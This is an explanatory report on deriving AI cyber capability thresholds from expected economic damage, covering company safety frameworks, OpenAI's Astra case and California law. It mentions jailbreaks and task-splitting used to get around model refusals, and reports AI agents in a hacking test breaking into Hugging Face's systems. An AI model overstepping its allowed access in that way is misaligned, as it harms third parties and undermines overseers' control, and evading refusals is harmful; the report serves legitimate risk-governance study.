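# Setting AI cyber capability thresholds by expected economic damage

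## How a limit on damage becomes a capability threshold

AI companies test whether their most advanced models can find flaws in software, write code that exploits them, or carry an attack through a whole network. When a model does well, its developer must decide whether attackers could do enough harm with it to justify restricting it, for instance by blocking some requests or limiting who may use it. But Halstead and Righetti (2026) point out in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that without an account of how an ability leads to harm, it is hard to tell whether a weak result means a model is safe or a strong one means it is too dangerous.

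One way to set a capability threshold is to start from the harm. A developer or lawmaker decides how much economic damage would be unacceptable, and analysts work back from that amount to the hacking ability that would cause it.

### Limits on abilities and limits on risk

Developers set out their rules for such decisions in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies for the most capable models of the day. Each framework lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for. If a model turns out to have one, the company adds safeguards or holds the model back. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in late 2023. More than a dozen companies followed after signing commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to the industry body Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The frameworks cover only severe, large-scale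 dangers, and the Forum saw agreement forming on three: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and AI systems that act on their own in harmful ways.

The condition that triggers further safeguards or limits on release is usually a capability threshold, meaning a stated ability of a model. Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, has one of the shortest: "The model is effective at real-world cyberoffense operations." *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists it alongside other developers' thresholds. Magic's threshold doesn't specify how much damage would follow or how likely that damage is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded review, gave it 0% on whether it expresses risk in numbers.

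A risk threshold limits the likelihood and size of harm, whatever capability causes it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) offers a template in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Aviation and nuclear power already have limits on risk that don't refer to any component of an aircraft or a reactor. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

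A model's abilities are an imperfect proxy for risk, because risk also depends on how many people want to attack, what resources they have, whether they can get the model and how well their targets defend themselves. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and seldom how likely that was, which can make thresholds too strict. But abilities are much easier to measure than risk, which is largely why capability thresholds became the most common kind, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Koessler and colleagues recommend setting a risk threshold first, using it to help choose the capability threshold, and relying mainly on the capability threshold for day-to-day decisions.

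With the risk expressed in dollars, their recommendation becomes a chain:

damage limit → attack scenarios → risk model → capability threshold → test → safeguard

The damage limit is the amount of economic harm that a framework or law treats as severe or catastrophic. Published limits range from $1 billion to $100 billion. The limit does not specify a likelihood, so somebody must add one before it can serve as a risk threshold. Analysts then use scenarios that describe who might attack what, and how. A risk model estimates the expected damage from each scenario, and the capability threshold is the level of AI ability at which that estimate passes the limit. A test must be able to detect when a model reaches this level, and a safeguard must bring the expected damage back under the limit. The developer should repeat the estimate once the safeguard is in place.

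Halstead and Righetti worked through the middle of this chain for one scenario, a data-destroying worm (malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself). They judged that the hardest step for an attacker is writing a rare and powerful kind of exploit. So they defined the test result to watch for as a study in which access to AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write one within three months of full-time work. They then estimated the damage that would follow from such a result, but left others to decide how much damage is acceptable, which cannot be determined with a risk model.

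### The basic formula

Expected damage is a sum over kinds of attack. For each kind, an analyst multiplies three numbers:

expected damage = attempts per year × chance of success × loss per success

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use this form for cyber risk in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They calculate expected damage with and without the AI model in the world, then subtract to find the added expected damage.

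Suppose criminals attempt one kind of attack 10,000 times a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. A new model then doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 6%.

| Invented case | Attempts | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 10,000 | 5% | $200,000 | $100 million |
| More attempts only | 20,000 | 5% | $200,000 | $200 million |
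| Better success rate only | 10,000 | 6% | $200,000 | $120 million |
| Both changes | 20,000 | 6% | $200,000 | $240 million |

The added expected damage is $140 million a year. Separately, the two changes would add $100 million and $20 million; the other $20 million arises because the extra attempts also succeed more often. The loss per success stays fixed at $200,000, as in the main calculations of Anterola and colleagues, where it is also fixed, although a model could raise it too. That amount is at least plausible, since *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) reports that the economist Sasha Romanosky put the typical cost of a cyber incident at about $200,000 in 2016.

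Setting a capability threshold means working back from a damage limit to the number of attempted attacks and the success rate that would produce it, and many combinations would. For example, a limit of $1 billion in added damage a year means a total of $1.1 billion. If 6% of attempts succeed, reaching that total would take about 92,000 attempts, more than nine times the original number. If there are 20,000 attempts, 27.5% of them would have to succeed. A model that automates crude attacks in bulk could therefore cause the same damage as one that makes each attack much more effective, but a developer would need different tests to catch them. Someone has to choose a scenario before the damage limit can be translated into a specific ability.

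Most attacks take several steps, so Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance of success by multiplying the chances of the steps, each conditional on the earlier ones having worked. Five steps at 55% each give about 5% overall. Raising one of them to 66% gives 6%, which is the whole improvement in the invented example. Raising it to 100% gives only about 9%, because the other four can still fail. A model that scores very high on one skill may therefore add little damage, unless that skill was the bottleneck. If one step had worked 1% of the time and the rest nearly always, a model that mastered it would raise the overall chance from about 1% to nearly 100%.

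For rare and very large attacks, the same multiplication gives an average that doesn't match the damage in any single year. Halstead and Righetti give the example of an attack that has a 20% chance of happening in a year and would cost $10 billion. The expected damage is $2 billion a year, but on average, four years in five would have no damage and the fifth would have $10 billion. In the invented example of 10,000 attempts, by contrast, the average is a fair forecast of the year if the attempts are independent of one another, because the number of successes will rarely be far from 500.

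Even so, numerical forecasts have advantages over verbal ones. Murray and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, argue that a prediction that uses words such as "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong than a numerical one, and so does less to improve the model behind it. A forecast that annual damage will exceed $1 billion can also be compared directly with a limit of $1 billion.

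### Uplift and baseline damage

Uplift is the increase in what an attacker can do with a model, compared with what the same attacker could do without it. Baseline damage is the cyber damage that would occur anyway. The two need separate estimates because uplift is an increase in ability, which causes damage only when attackers use it. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) describes a shortcut for estimating the added damage, which is to multiply baseline damage by the percentage increase that AI causes. The $140 million in the invented example is a 140% increase on a baseline of $100 million, but it would be a 0.14% increase on a baseline of $100 billion, far too small to notice in the statistics.

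Developers define "without the model" differently. When the Frontier Model Forum surveyed its members in June 2025, Anthropic made its first assessment of a model's risk against a fixed 2023 baseline. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta compared a model with whatever tools were already available, including, for Microsoft and Meta, other AI models. A moving baseline measures what one release adds, but the Forum warns that it also allows "risk creep". For example, if eight successive models each added $140 million a year in damage over the one before, they would add $1.12 billion in total and pass a $1 billion limit, even though each addition was far below it.

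The difference can also be negative, because defenders use AI to find and fix the same flaws. If that lowers an attack's chance of success enough, expected damage falls even as attempts rise.

### What counts as economic damage

The formula's loss per success depends on which costs an analyst includes. Lukosiute and colleagues distinguish four kinds. Direct losses are money that passes from victim to criminal through theft, fraud or ransom. According to *Who Pays?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the American fuel pipeline operator Colonial Pipeline paid hackers $4.4 million in 2021, and the casino company Caesars paid $15 million in 2023. Response costs are what a victim spends afterwards on outside investigators, replacement equipment, lawyers, fines and compensation. Defence spending is money spent to prevent incidents. Indirect losses cover the rest, including interrupted business,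 public services that people cannot reach, stolen intellectual property, customers who stay away and, in hospitals, deaths.

Economists do not treat all these losses alike. Stolen money is a transfer. If a thief takes $1 million, the victim loses $1 million and the thief gains nearly as much, after laundering costs. The victim is harmed, and society loses the labour that goes into stealing and chasing the money, but the goods that the money can buy still exist. When an attack halts a car factory, society loses output, because the cars it would have built do not exist. Even then, the company's lost sales can overstate society's loss, since the factory may catch up later with overtime, or customers may buy from a rival.

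The 2025 hack that stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for weeks shows how much a damage total depends on which losses are counted. The German broadcaster DW reported that the hack affected more than 5,000 organisations and cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), the vast majority of it in lost manufacturing output at the company and its suppliers. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, which produced the estimate, counts business interruption and supply-chain interruption along with incident response and the rebuilding of IT systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. Lukosiute and colleagues classify business interruption as an indirect loss, and they exclude indirect losses from their estimate of global damage because measuring them takes too much subjective judgment. Their method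 would leave out most of the cost of the Jaguar Land Rover hack, apparently the costliest cyber event in British history.

Organisations pay for defence whether or not any attack succeeds, so defence spending does not belong in loss per success. A model that frightened companies into buying more protection would increase damage under this definition without causing any more break-ins. An analyst who wants to include this spending has to add it separately.

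### Who the attackers are

The number of attempts and the chance of success depend on the attacker. The usual scale for attackers comes from RAND, an American research institute, which in 2024 defined five levels of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) by the resources behind a single operation. The counts in the last column are rough estimates from Halstead and Righetti's small survey of security experts and forecasters.

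| Level | People and time | Budget for one operation | Typical attackers | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | About 1 million |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups | 100–1,000 |
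| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | States such as North Korea and Iran | 10–50 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, such as the US and China | About 5 |

Each level includes the abilities of those below it. RAND designed the scale for a narrower purpose, preventing theft of the files that contain a trained AI model, and the scale reduces money, skill, staff and existing access to one dimension. From OC2 upward, the budgets exclude infrastructure that the attacker already has, and a state that has built its tools can reuse them at much lower cost.

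The number of attempts depends on how often each attacker tries, as well as on how many attackers there are. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett et al., 2025) estimates separately how many actors would try an attack and how often each would try it in a year. Attempts can far outnumber attackers. RAND, for example, describes the top states as able to run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year.

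The levels can be used to express uplift in the formula's terms. If a model lets a lone OC2 hacker do what used to take an OC3 group, the pool of people able to mount that attack grows from about a thousand at most to tens of thousands, though many of them would never want to mount one. Similar help for an OC5 state adds nobody to the pool, so any added damage has to come from the other terms: more operations, a higher success rate or a larger loss each time.

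## How AI companies define severe cyber harm, and what they decided

Of seven large AI developers, only OpenAI and xAI have put a dollar amount on severe harm in their safety policies. OpenAI's amount is "hundreds of billions of dollars" and xAI's is $1 billion. Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic have described severe cyber harm in words or listed only the abilities that could lead to it.

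A dollar amount helps set a capability threshold only if someone works out how much capability would cause that much damage. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI looked for this reasoning in twelve companies' frameworks and reported in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that none had published probability or severity scores for its risk models. OpenAI nevertheless had two cyber thresholds, and in 2026 it delayed and restricted a model that crossed the higher one.

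### OpenAI's two damage limits

A footnote in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy the company applies to its most capable models, contains the larger of OpenAI's two limits. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage". OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms. The definition does not specify a time period or whether the damage must come from a single attack. The dollar figure is also imprecise, since $200 billion and $900 billion would both fit. Even $200 billion is about 80 times the estimated cost of the Jaguar Land Rover hack.

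OpenAI uses this definition to choose which areas of AI capability to test most closely. An area qualifies if it meets five criteria. OpenAI must be able to describe a plausible way for AI to cause severe harm in that area, and to measure the capabilities involved. The harm must be severe under the definition. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with older tools, such as those available in 2021. People must either feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to remedy it. Three areas currently qualify: cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that speeds up AI research.

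Neither of OpenAI's two cyber capability thresholds, High and Critical, refers to a dollar amount. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. A model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can develop working zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker does not yet know about, for flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

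OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a High model and during development for a Critical model. When it published this version of the framework in April 2025, it had not yet specified what safeguards would be enough for a Critical model, and it committed to halting development of any such model until it had.

OpenAI explains why each threshold matters, but its explanation doesn't include the numbers needed to calculate expected damage. A High model could upset the balance between attackers and defenders by automating existing kinds of attack and increasing their volume. That harm would be mostly cumulative, so it fits poorly with the requirement that harm be felt at once or be impossible to remedy. Extra fraud and ransomware would build up over months, giving companies and police some chance to respond. The danger from a Critical model is closer to single-event harm, because one attacker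 could hack military or industrial systems.

OpenAI's smaller limit is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that describes how the company complies with AI laws in California and the European Union. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI notes that its *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently, because that policy reflects the company's own evolving approach and can go beyond what the law requires.

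The two documents' limits differ by a factor of at least 100, but their cyber thresholds are almost the same. The *Governance Framework* sorts models into three tiers. A model in the lowest tier offers no more than public resources do, or gives material help with known attack methods. The middle tier repeats the wording of the High threshold and adds that the help goes to "small organizations". The top tier repeats the Critical threshold nearly word for word.

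If OpenAI had worked back from each amount, it would probably have arrived at two different sets of abilities. An attack that halts one large manufacturer for weeks can cost more than $1 billion, as the Jaguar Land Rover hack did. Damage of $200 billion would probably require attackers to disable a great many companies, or a service that much of the economy depends on. The same thresholds could still suit both limits if a model able to help with the smaller attack could nearly always help with the larger one, but OpenAI doesn't argue this in its explanations of the thresholds. The tiers contain no probabilities or dollar amounts, but OpenAI writes that it estimates the severity and probability of cyber harm and that its tiers incorporate risk estimates, so it may have unpublished calculations.

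### Definitions at the other companies

xAI's limit is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or "cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure", as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes it. This restricts the attacker's motive and target as well as the amount. Read literally, it would exclude a criminal gang that cost retailers $5 billion, because the gang would be neither terrorists nor attacking critical infrastructure. It would therefore leave out most ordinary cybercrime, however large the total became.

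The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) sets out the cyber thresholds of Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft as they stood in January 2026. Google DeepMind's threshold comes closest to measuring added expected damage, because a model reaches it by providing enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks "for additional expected harm at severe scale". However, Google DeepMind does not say how much harm counts as "severe", and SaferAI's reviewers scored the company's description of the harm it wants to avoid at 10%.

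Google DeepMind's threshold also depends on more than the model's ability. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. For example, a model that can automate whole attacks has the ability OpenAI describes, but it may add little expected harm if strong safeguards keep most criminals from using it, or if defenders benefit from it as much as attackers do. Google DeepMind specifies a comparison with a world "without generative AI". This fixed baseline avoids the "risk creep" that comes from comparing each model with its predecessor.

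Meta starts from three outcomes that it wants to prevent:

- **Cyber 1:** AI automatically breaks into and takes over a company-sized network that follows the best security practices.
- **Cyber 2:** AI automatically finds critical zero-day flaws in popular, well-secured software and reliably exploits them before defenders can find and fix them.
- **Cyber 3:** Fraud and scams on a large scale cause widespread economic damage to individuals or companies.

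Only Cyber 3 mentions economic damage, but it doesn't specify an amount. It is also the clearest example of cumulative harm in any of these frameworks, because no single scam would be catastrophic. A scammer has to win a victim's trust over a long exchange and may never need to break into a computer, so a test of exploit writing could miss this danger.

For Cyber 1, Meta also describes a scenario, which SaferAI's reviewers reproduce. An attacker uses AI to hold a company to ransom or steal its most important intellectual property, either quickly or for much less than such a service costs on the black market. The black-market price is a useful baseline for an economic model. If hiring a skilled criminal costs $100,000 and AI does the same job for $1,000, many more people can afford to try. Meta does not estimate how many would. It lists the enabling ability as reliably completing complex hacking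 exercises at a professional level, so in practice it still assesses the outcome with a capability test.

Amazon and Microsoft define their thresholds by what an attacker could do with the model's help, and neither specifies an amount of damage. Amazon considers a moderately skilled attacker with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. A model crosses the threshold if it gives this person "material uplift", beyond what public research and tools offer, in finding new, high-value flaws and automating their exploitation. At High, one of Microsoft's four levels, a model gives meaningful uplift to someone of low to medium skill who wants to carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure. At Critical, a model either helps a low-skilled attacker find and exploit major flaws, or enables an expert group with ample resources to use new and effective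 strategies against well-defended targets.

Anthropic wrote in its 2025 policy that the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" could pose serious risks, for example through discovering new chains of zero-day exploits or running large intrusions that are hard to detect. It added that the exact threshold and the safeguards it would require were "not clear at present". Anthropic dropped the category in version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, without deciding either, according to Anterola and colleagues. It still tests its models for hacking ability, but does not commit in its policy to adding safeguards if a model reaches a particular result.

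Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold but still restricted the release of one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Without a threshold, outsiders have no published condition against which to check that decision, or a later decision to release a similar model more widely.

The table compares the damage limits and cyber thresholds. The baselines for Meta and Microsoft, and for Anthropic's 2025 policy, are the ones the companies reported in the Forum's June 2025 survey.

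| Framework | Amount of damage | Single event or cumulative | Ability or outcome | Compared with what baseline | Which attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not specified | Ability | Tools of 2021 when choosing areas to track; none in the cyber thresholds | Not specified |
| OpenAI, *Governance Framework* | $1 billion | Single event | Ability | Public resources, in the lowest tier | Small organisations, in the middle tier |
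| xAI | $1 billion | Not specified | Outcome | Not specified in the limit | Terrorists attacking critical infrastructure |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe scale" | Not specified | Outcome | No generative AI | Not specified |
| Meta | None | Cumulative for scams; otherwise not specified | Outcome | Available tools, including other AI models | Not specified |
| Amazon | None | Not specified | Ability | Public research and tools | Moderately skilled |
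| Microsoft | None | Not specified | Ability | Available tools, including other AI models | Low to medium skill; also experts at the Critical level |
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | None | Not specified | Ability, with the threshold undecided | Tools of 2023 | Not specified |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | No cyber threshold | – | – | – | – |

Some of these classifications are debatable. For instance, Anterola and colleagues classify Google DeepMind's threshold as outcome-based, while the Forum lists it as a capability threshold.

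### What the industry agrees on

Although AI companies use different wording, the Frontier Model Forum sees them agreeing on two dangers: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can carry out a whole attack without human involvement. Nearly every company also treats a model's discovery of zero-day exploits as a major warning sign, because such a model is no longer limited to flaws that defenders already know about.

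The companies' agreement is limited because the key words have no shared definition. Companies write that uplift must be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum acknowledges that each developer has to judge how much that is. Several thresholds apply only to attacks on "hardened" or fully updated targets, but companies don't agree on which security measures count as best practice. The Forum's list of thresholds also includes the cyber capability from Anthropic's 2025 policy, without noting that Anthropic had left the threshold open. The Forum published the list in the same month that Anthropic dropped the category.

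The thresholds also focus on attackers with little skill. In RAND's terms, companies worry mainly about AI lifting OC1 and OC2 attackers to a higher level. The Forum notes that the frameworks generally do not discuss highly skilled, well-resourced groups, which may be able to cause the most harm. The reason it gives is that such groups gain less from AI at first and may pay more attention to international norms. This reasoning may be right about how often they would attack, but expected damage also depends on the loss from each successful attack. A small increase in the chance that a state disables a power grid could matter more than a large increase in petty crime, yet might not cross a threshold written for novices.

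The Frontier Model Forum leaves open whether companies should measure uplift across a population of novice attackers or for one group attempting one very large attack. Anyone calculating damage has to settle this first, because the two cases involve different numbers of attempts and different losses. The Forum also lists how a model's test performance translates into risk as an unsolved problem.

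The Forum recommends a method close to the chain from damage limit to capability threshold. It says developers should start with the worst plausible outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure or large economic losses from data breaches. They can draw on past disasters, including the Morris worm of 1988 and the NotPetya attack of 2017. Each scenario should specify the attacker, the flaws and techniques used, the stages of the attack and its "estimated impact". Developers should then identify the steps that are hardest for attackers and test whether a model makes them easier. A company that followed this advice would have a damage estimate for each threshold, but none of the thresholds the Forum collected includes one.

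The Forum is sceptical of going further and using risk thresholds directly, because future risks are too complex and uncertain for companies to apply them reliably. It prefers that developers use several kinds of test together to judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, since one result will rarely be enough. It also admits that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is sufficient. This approach makes sense while tests are imperfect, but it gives outsiders little to check. Two companies could see the same results and reach opposite decisions without either breaking its own rules.

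### A damage limit without a probability

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The review assessed whether each company had set a risk tolerance, a statement of how much risk it was willing to accept that includes both a severity and a probability. Meta scored highest on this with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%.

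OpenAI's definition of severe harm, "hundreds of billions of dollars" in damage, scored 10% on the criterion for combining severity with probability, because OpenAI does not state what probability of such damage it would accept. A one-in-100 chance per year of causing $200 billion in damage is an expected $2 billion a year, while a one-in-10,000 chance is an expected $20 million. OpenAI's definition is consistent with accepting either risk or neither, so it cannot serve as a risk tolerance. It can still be used for OpenAI's more modest purpose of separating areas where AI might cause a catastrophe from areas where it could not.

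Companies scored higher for describing harm in words, with Meta receiving 75% for its list of outcomes and xAI 50% for its limit. But almost no company explained how it had chosen what to accept, whether by consulting outsiders or by comparing itself with other industries. No company set clear numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of harmful requests that may get through. Without such a target, a developer could not tell when its safeguards were good enough, even if it had a well-defined damage limit.

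The reviewers also criticise the "marginal risk" clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 policies. These clauses let a company consider its competitors when deciding how strong its own safeguards must be. The economic logic is partly sound, because releasing another model may add little damage if criminals can already use an equally capable one elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, safeguards can weaken across the whole industry.

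The scores warrant some caution because the reviewers graded what companies had written, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of the Emirati firm G42, which came third in its assessment. The reviewers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Aviation regulators can draw on decades of accidents when they set a probability, whereas AI companies have to set one for attacks that have not happened yet. That is a good reason to give wide ranges of uncertainty but a weaker reason to state no probability at all, because a company that releases a model accepts some level of risk whether or not it states one.

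### From High to Critical at OpenAI

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cyber, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It later rated other models High, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The next step up came in August, while the company was developing a model called Astra.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert judgment (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all agentic use of the model for dangerous actions. The announcement contains no estimate of the damage Astra might cause.

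OpenAI's security was already under scrutiny after an accident earlier in the summer, when AI agents taking one of its hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as the company's two reasons for slowing down. OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, and it was still holding back its largest planned training run. The framework's 2025 text called for a halt to development until OpenAI had specified safeguards for a Critical model, but the company stopped only the work that did not meet the new security rules.

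In the same announcement, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity. It did not publish a matching estimate of the damage that monitoring would prevent, so readers cannot judge from this estimate whether the safeguards are excessive or inadequate. OpenAI also announced that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework* to cover safeguards throughout training, but when it rated Astra two weeks later, it still used the Critical threshold from 2025.

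OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. The strongest evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's own experts gave the model a goal and supervised it without offering ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also found, within 12 hours, a way to gain higher privileges in a well-defended operating system.

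Outside testers' results were more mixed. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Whether this conflicts with OpenAI's rating depends on the meaning of "hardened" and "many", which the threshold doesn't define. It seems reasonable that OpenAI treated the model as Critical given what its own experts saw, especially since tests can only show the minimum a model can do. Someone who read the threshold more strictly could still have rated Astra High.

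OpenAI rated Astra on what the model could do, and did not cite estimated damage as a reason. Later in the system card, OpenAI lists three catastrophes that its safeguards should prevent: an exploit that could spread by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into international financial systems "with multibillion-dollar consequences". A loss of several billion dollars would exceed the $1 billion in the *Governance Framework* but fall far short of the hundreds of billions in the *Preparedness Framework*. For each scenario, OpenAI considers whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort that attackers need, but does not convert this uplift into an amount of damage.

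OpenAI's published card summarises a longer internal report and omits details that could help attackers. The longer report may contain damage estimates, but the card has none. Keeping information from attackers doesn't fully explain the omission, because an expected loss in dollars would probably be of little use to them.

### Restricted release as a safeguard

OpenAI released Astra to the public but at first limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to extend them to defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI reports that Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write an exploit demonstrating a flaw under the normal safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Defenders want such exploits because they show which flaws are dangerous enough to fix first, but attackers can use them to break into systems.

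In the formula for expected damage, restricted release mainly reduces the number of attackers who can use the model's full abilities, but not to zero. OpenAI's list of threats includes criminals who take over a trusted user's account and users who split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. Attackers can also try jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Before the release, OpenAI reported that in tests with such prompts, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

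The reduction in damage can differ greatly from 91.5%. Protection is weaker in practice because an attacker who fails can try another prompt, but OpenAI also strengthens it with separate systems that block harmful answers and ban users. Anterola and colleagues account for this in their model with a single multiplier for how a company releases its AI. The multiplier is 1 for ordinary public access, lower for restricted access, and can be higher if the company publishes the AI's files for anyone to download. They chose these values for illustration, and they describe the evidence on how well release conditions work as the weakest part of their model. OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but it did not say how much expected damage remained.

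OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November and rated both Critical in cyber (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). Three months earlier, it had described GPT-5.6 Sol as High. OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical, so a model that might add $2 billion in damage a year would get the same rating as a later one that might add $200 billion.

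## How laws and official codes define catastrophic cyber harm

California and New York both set the threshold for catastrophic harm at $1 billion. A cyberattack could cost many times that and still fall outside their laws, because both states count only property damage from a single incident and generally leave out attacks that people carry out with a model's help. The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI includes those attacks but doesn't set a monetary threshold.

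### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report certain serious incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model's abilities could pose a "catastrophic risk". The law defines how much damage counts as catastrophic but leaves each company to set its own capability thresholds.

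A California State Assembly committee went through the definition in September 2025, shortly before the bill became law. A catastrophic risk has to meet all of these conditions:

- The risk is "foreseeable and material".
- The developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of the model, would materially contribute to the harm.
- The harm kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes "damage to, or loss of, property" exceeding $1 billion.
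- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or evades the control of its developer or user; or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

An earlier draft, which the California State Assembly analysed in July 2025, set the limits at 100 deaths or $1 billion. Legislators later lowered the first limit to 50 people but did not change the dollar amount.

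SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to likelihood only in the phrase "foreseeable and material," which gives no number. A company can't tell from it whether a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1 billion attack counts. The law requires companies to describe how they manage catastrophic risks and to do what they have described, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't forbid any level of risk.

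A company can therefore break the law without causing any damage. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of this kind of violation. The group claimed that OpenAI had not followed its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated High for cyber. OpenAI disputed the claim.

### Attacks by people and attacks by models

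SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with a biological weapon but not with hacking. A cyberattack qualifies only if the model itself carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal who uses a model to write malicious code, picks the victims and launches the attack is supplying that oversight. On the natural reading, this attack is not a catastrophic risk, however much it costs.

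SB 53's definition excludes much of what companies test for. Amazon's and Microsoft's cyber thresholds concern how much a model helps a person with limited skill, and the worm that Halstead and Righetti modelled is also made by a human hacker with AI assistance. A company that set its thresholds only to satisfy SB 53 could ignore how much its models help human attackers and test only whether the models can run attacks alone.

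California's legislature had earlier passed SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill set its threshold for cyber harm at $500 million in damage from attacks on critical infrastructure, whether a model conducted the attacks or gave "precise instructions" for them. It also covered a "series of cyberattacks", so damage from several smaller attacks could be added together. SB 53 doubled the dollar amount, but dropping human attackers and requiring the damage to come from a single incident probably narrowed the law more.

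Lawyers could still argue about attacks that are only partly autonomous. Suppose a criminal tells a model to extort money from hospitals and leaves it running for a month. The attack plausibly qualifies, because the criminal chose the goal but did not supervise the model. The attack plausibly doesn't qualify if the criminal checks in once a day to approve the ransom demands.

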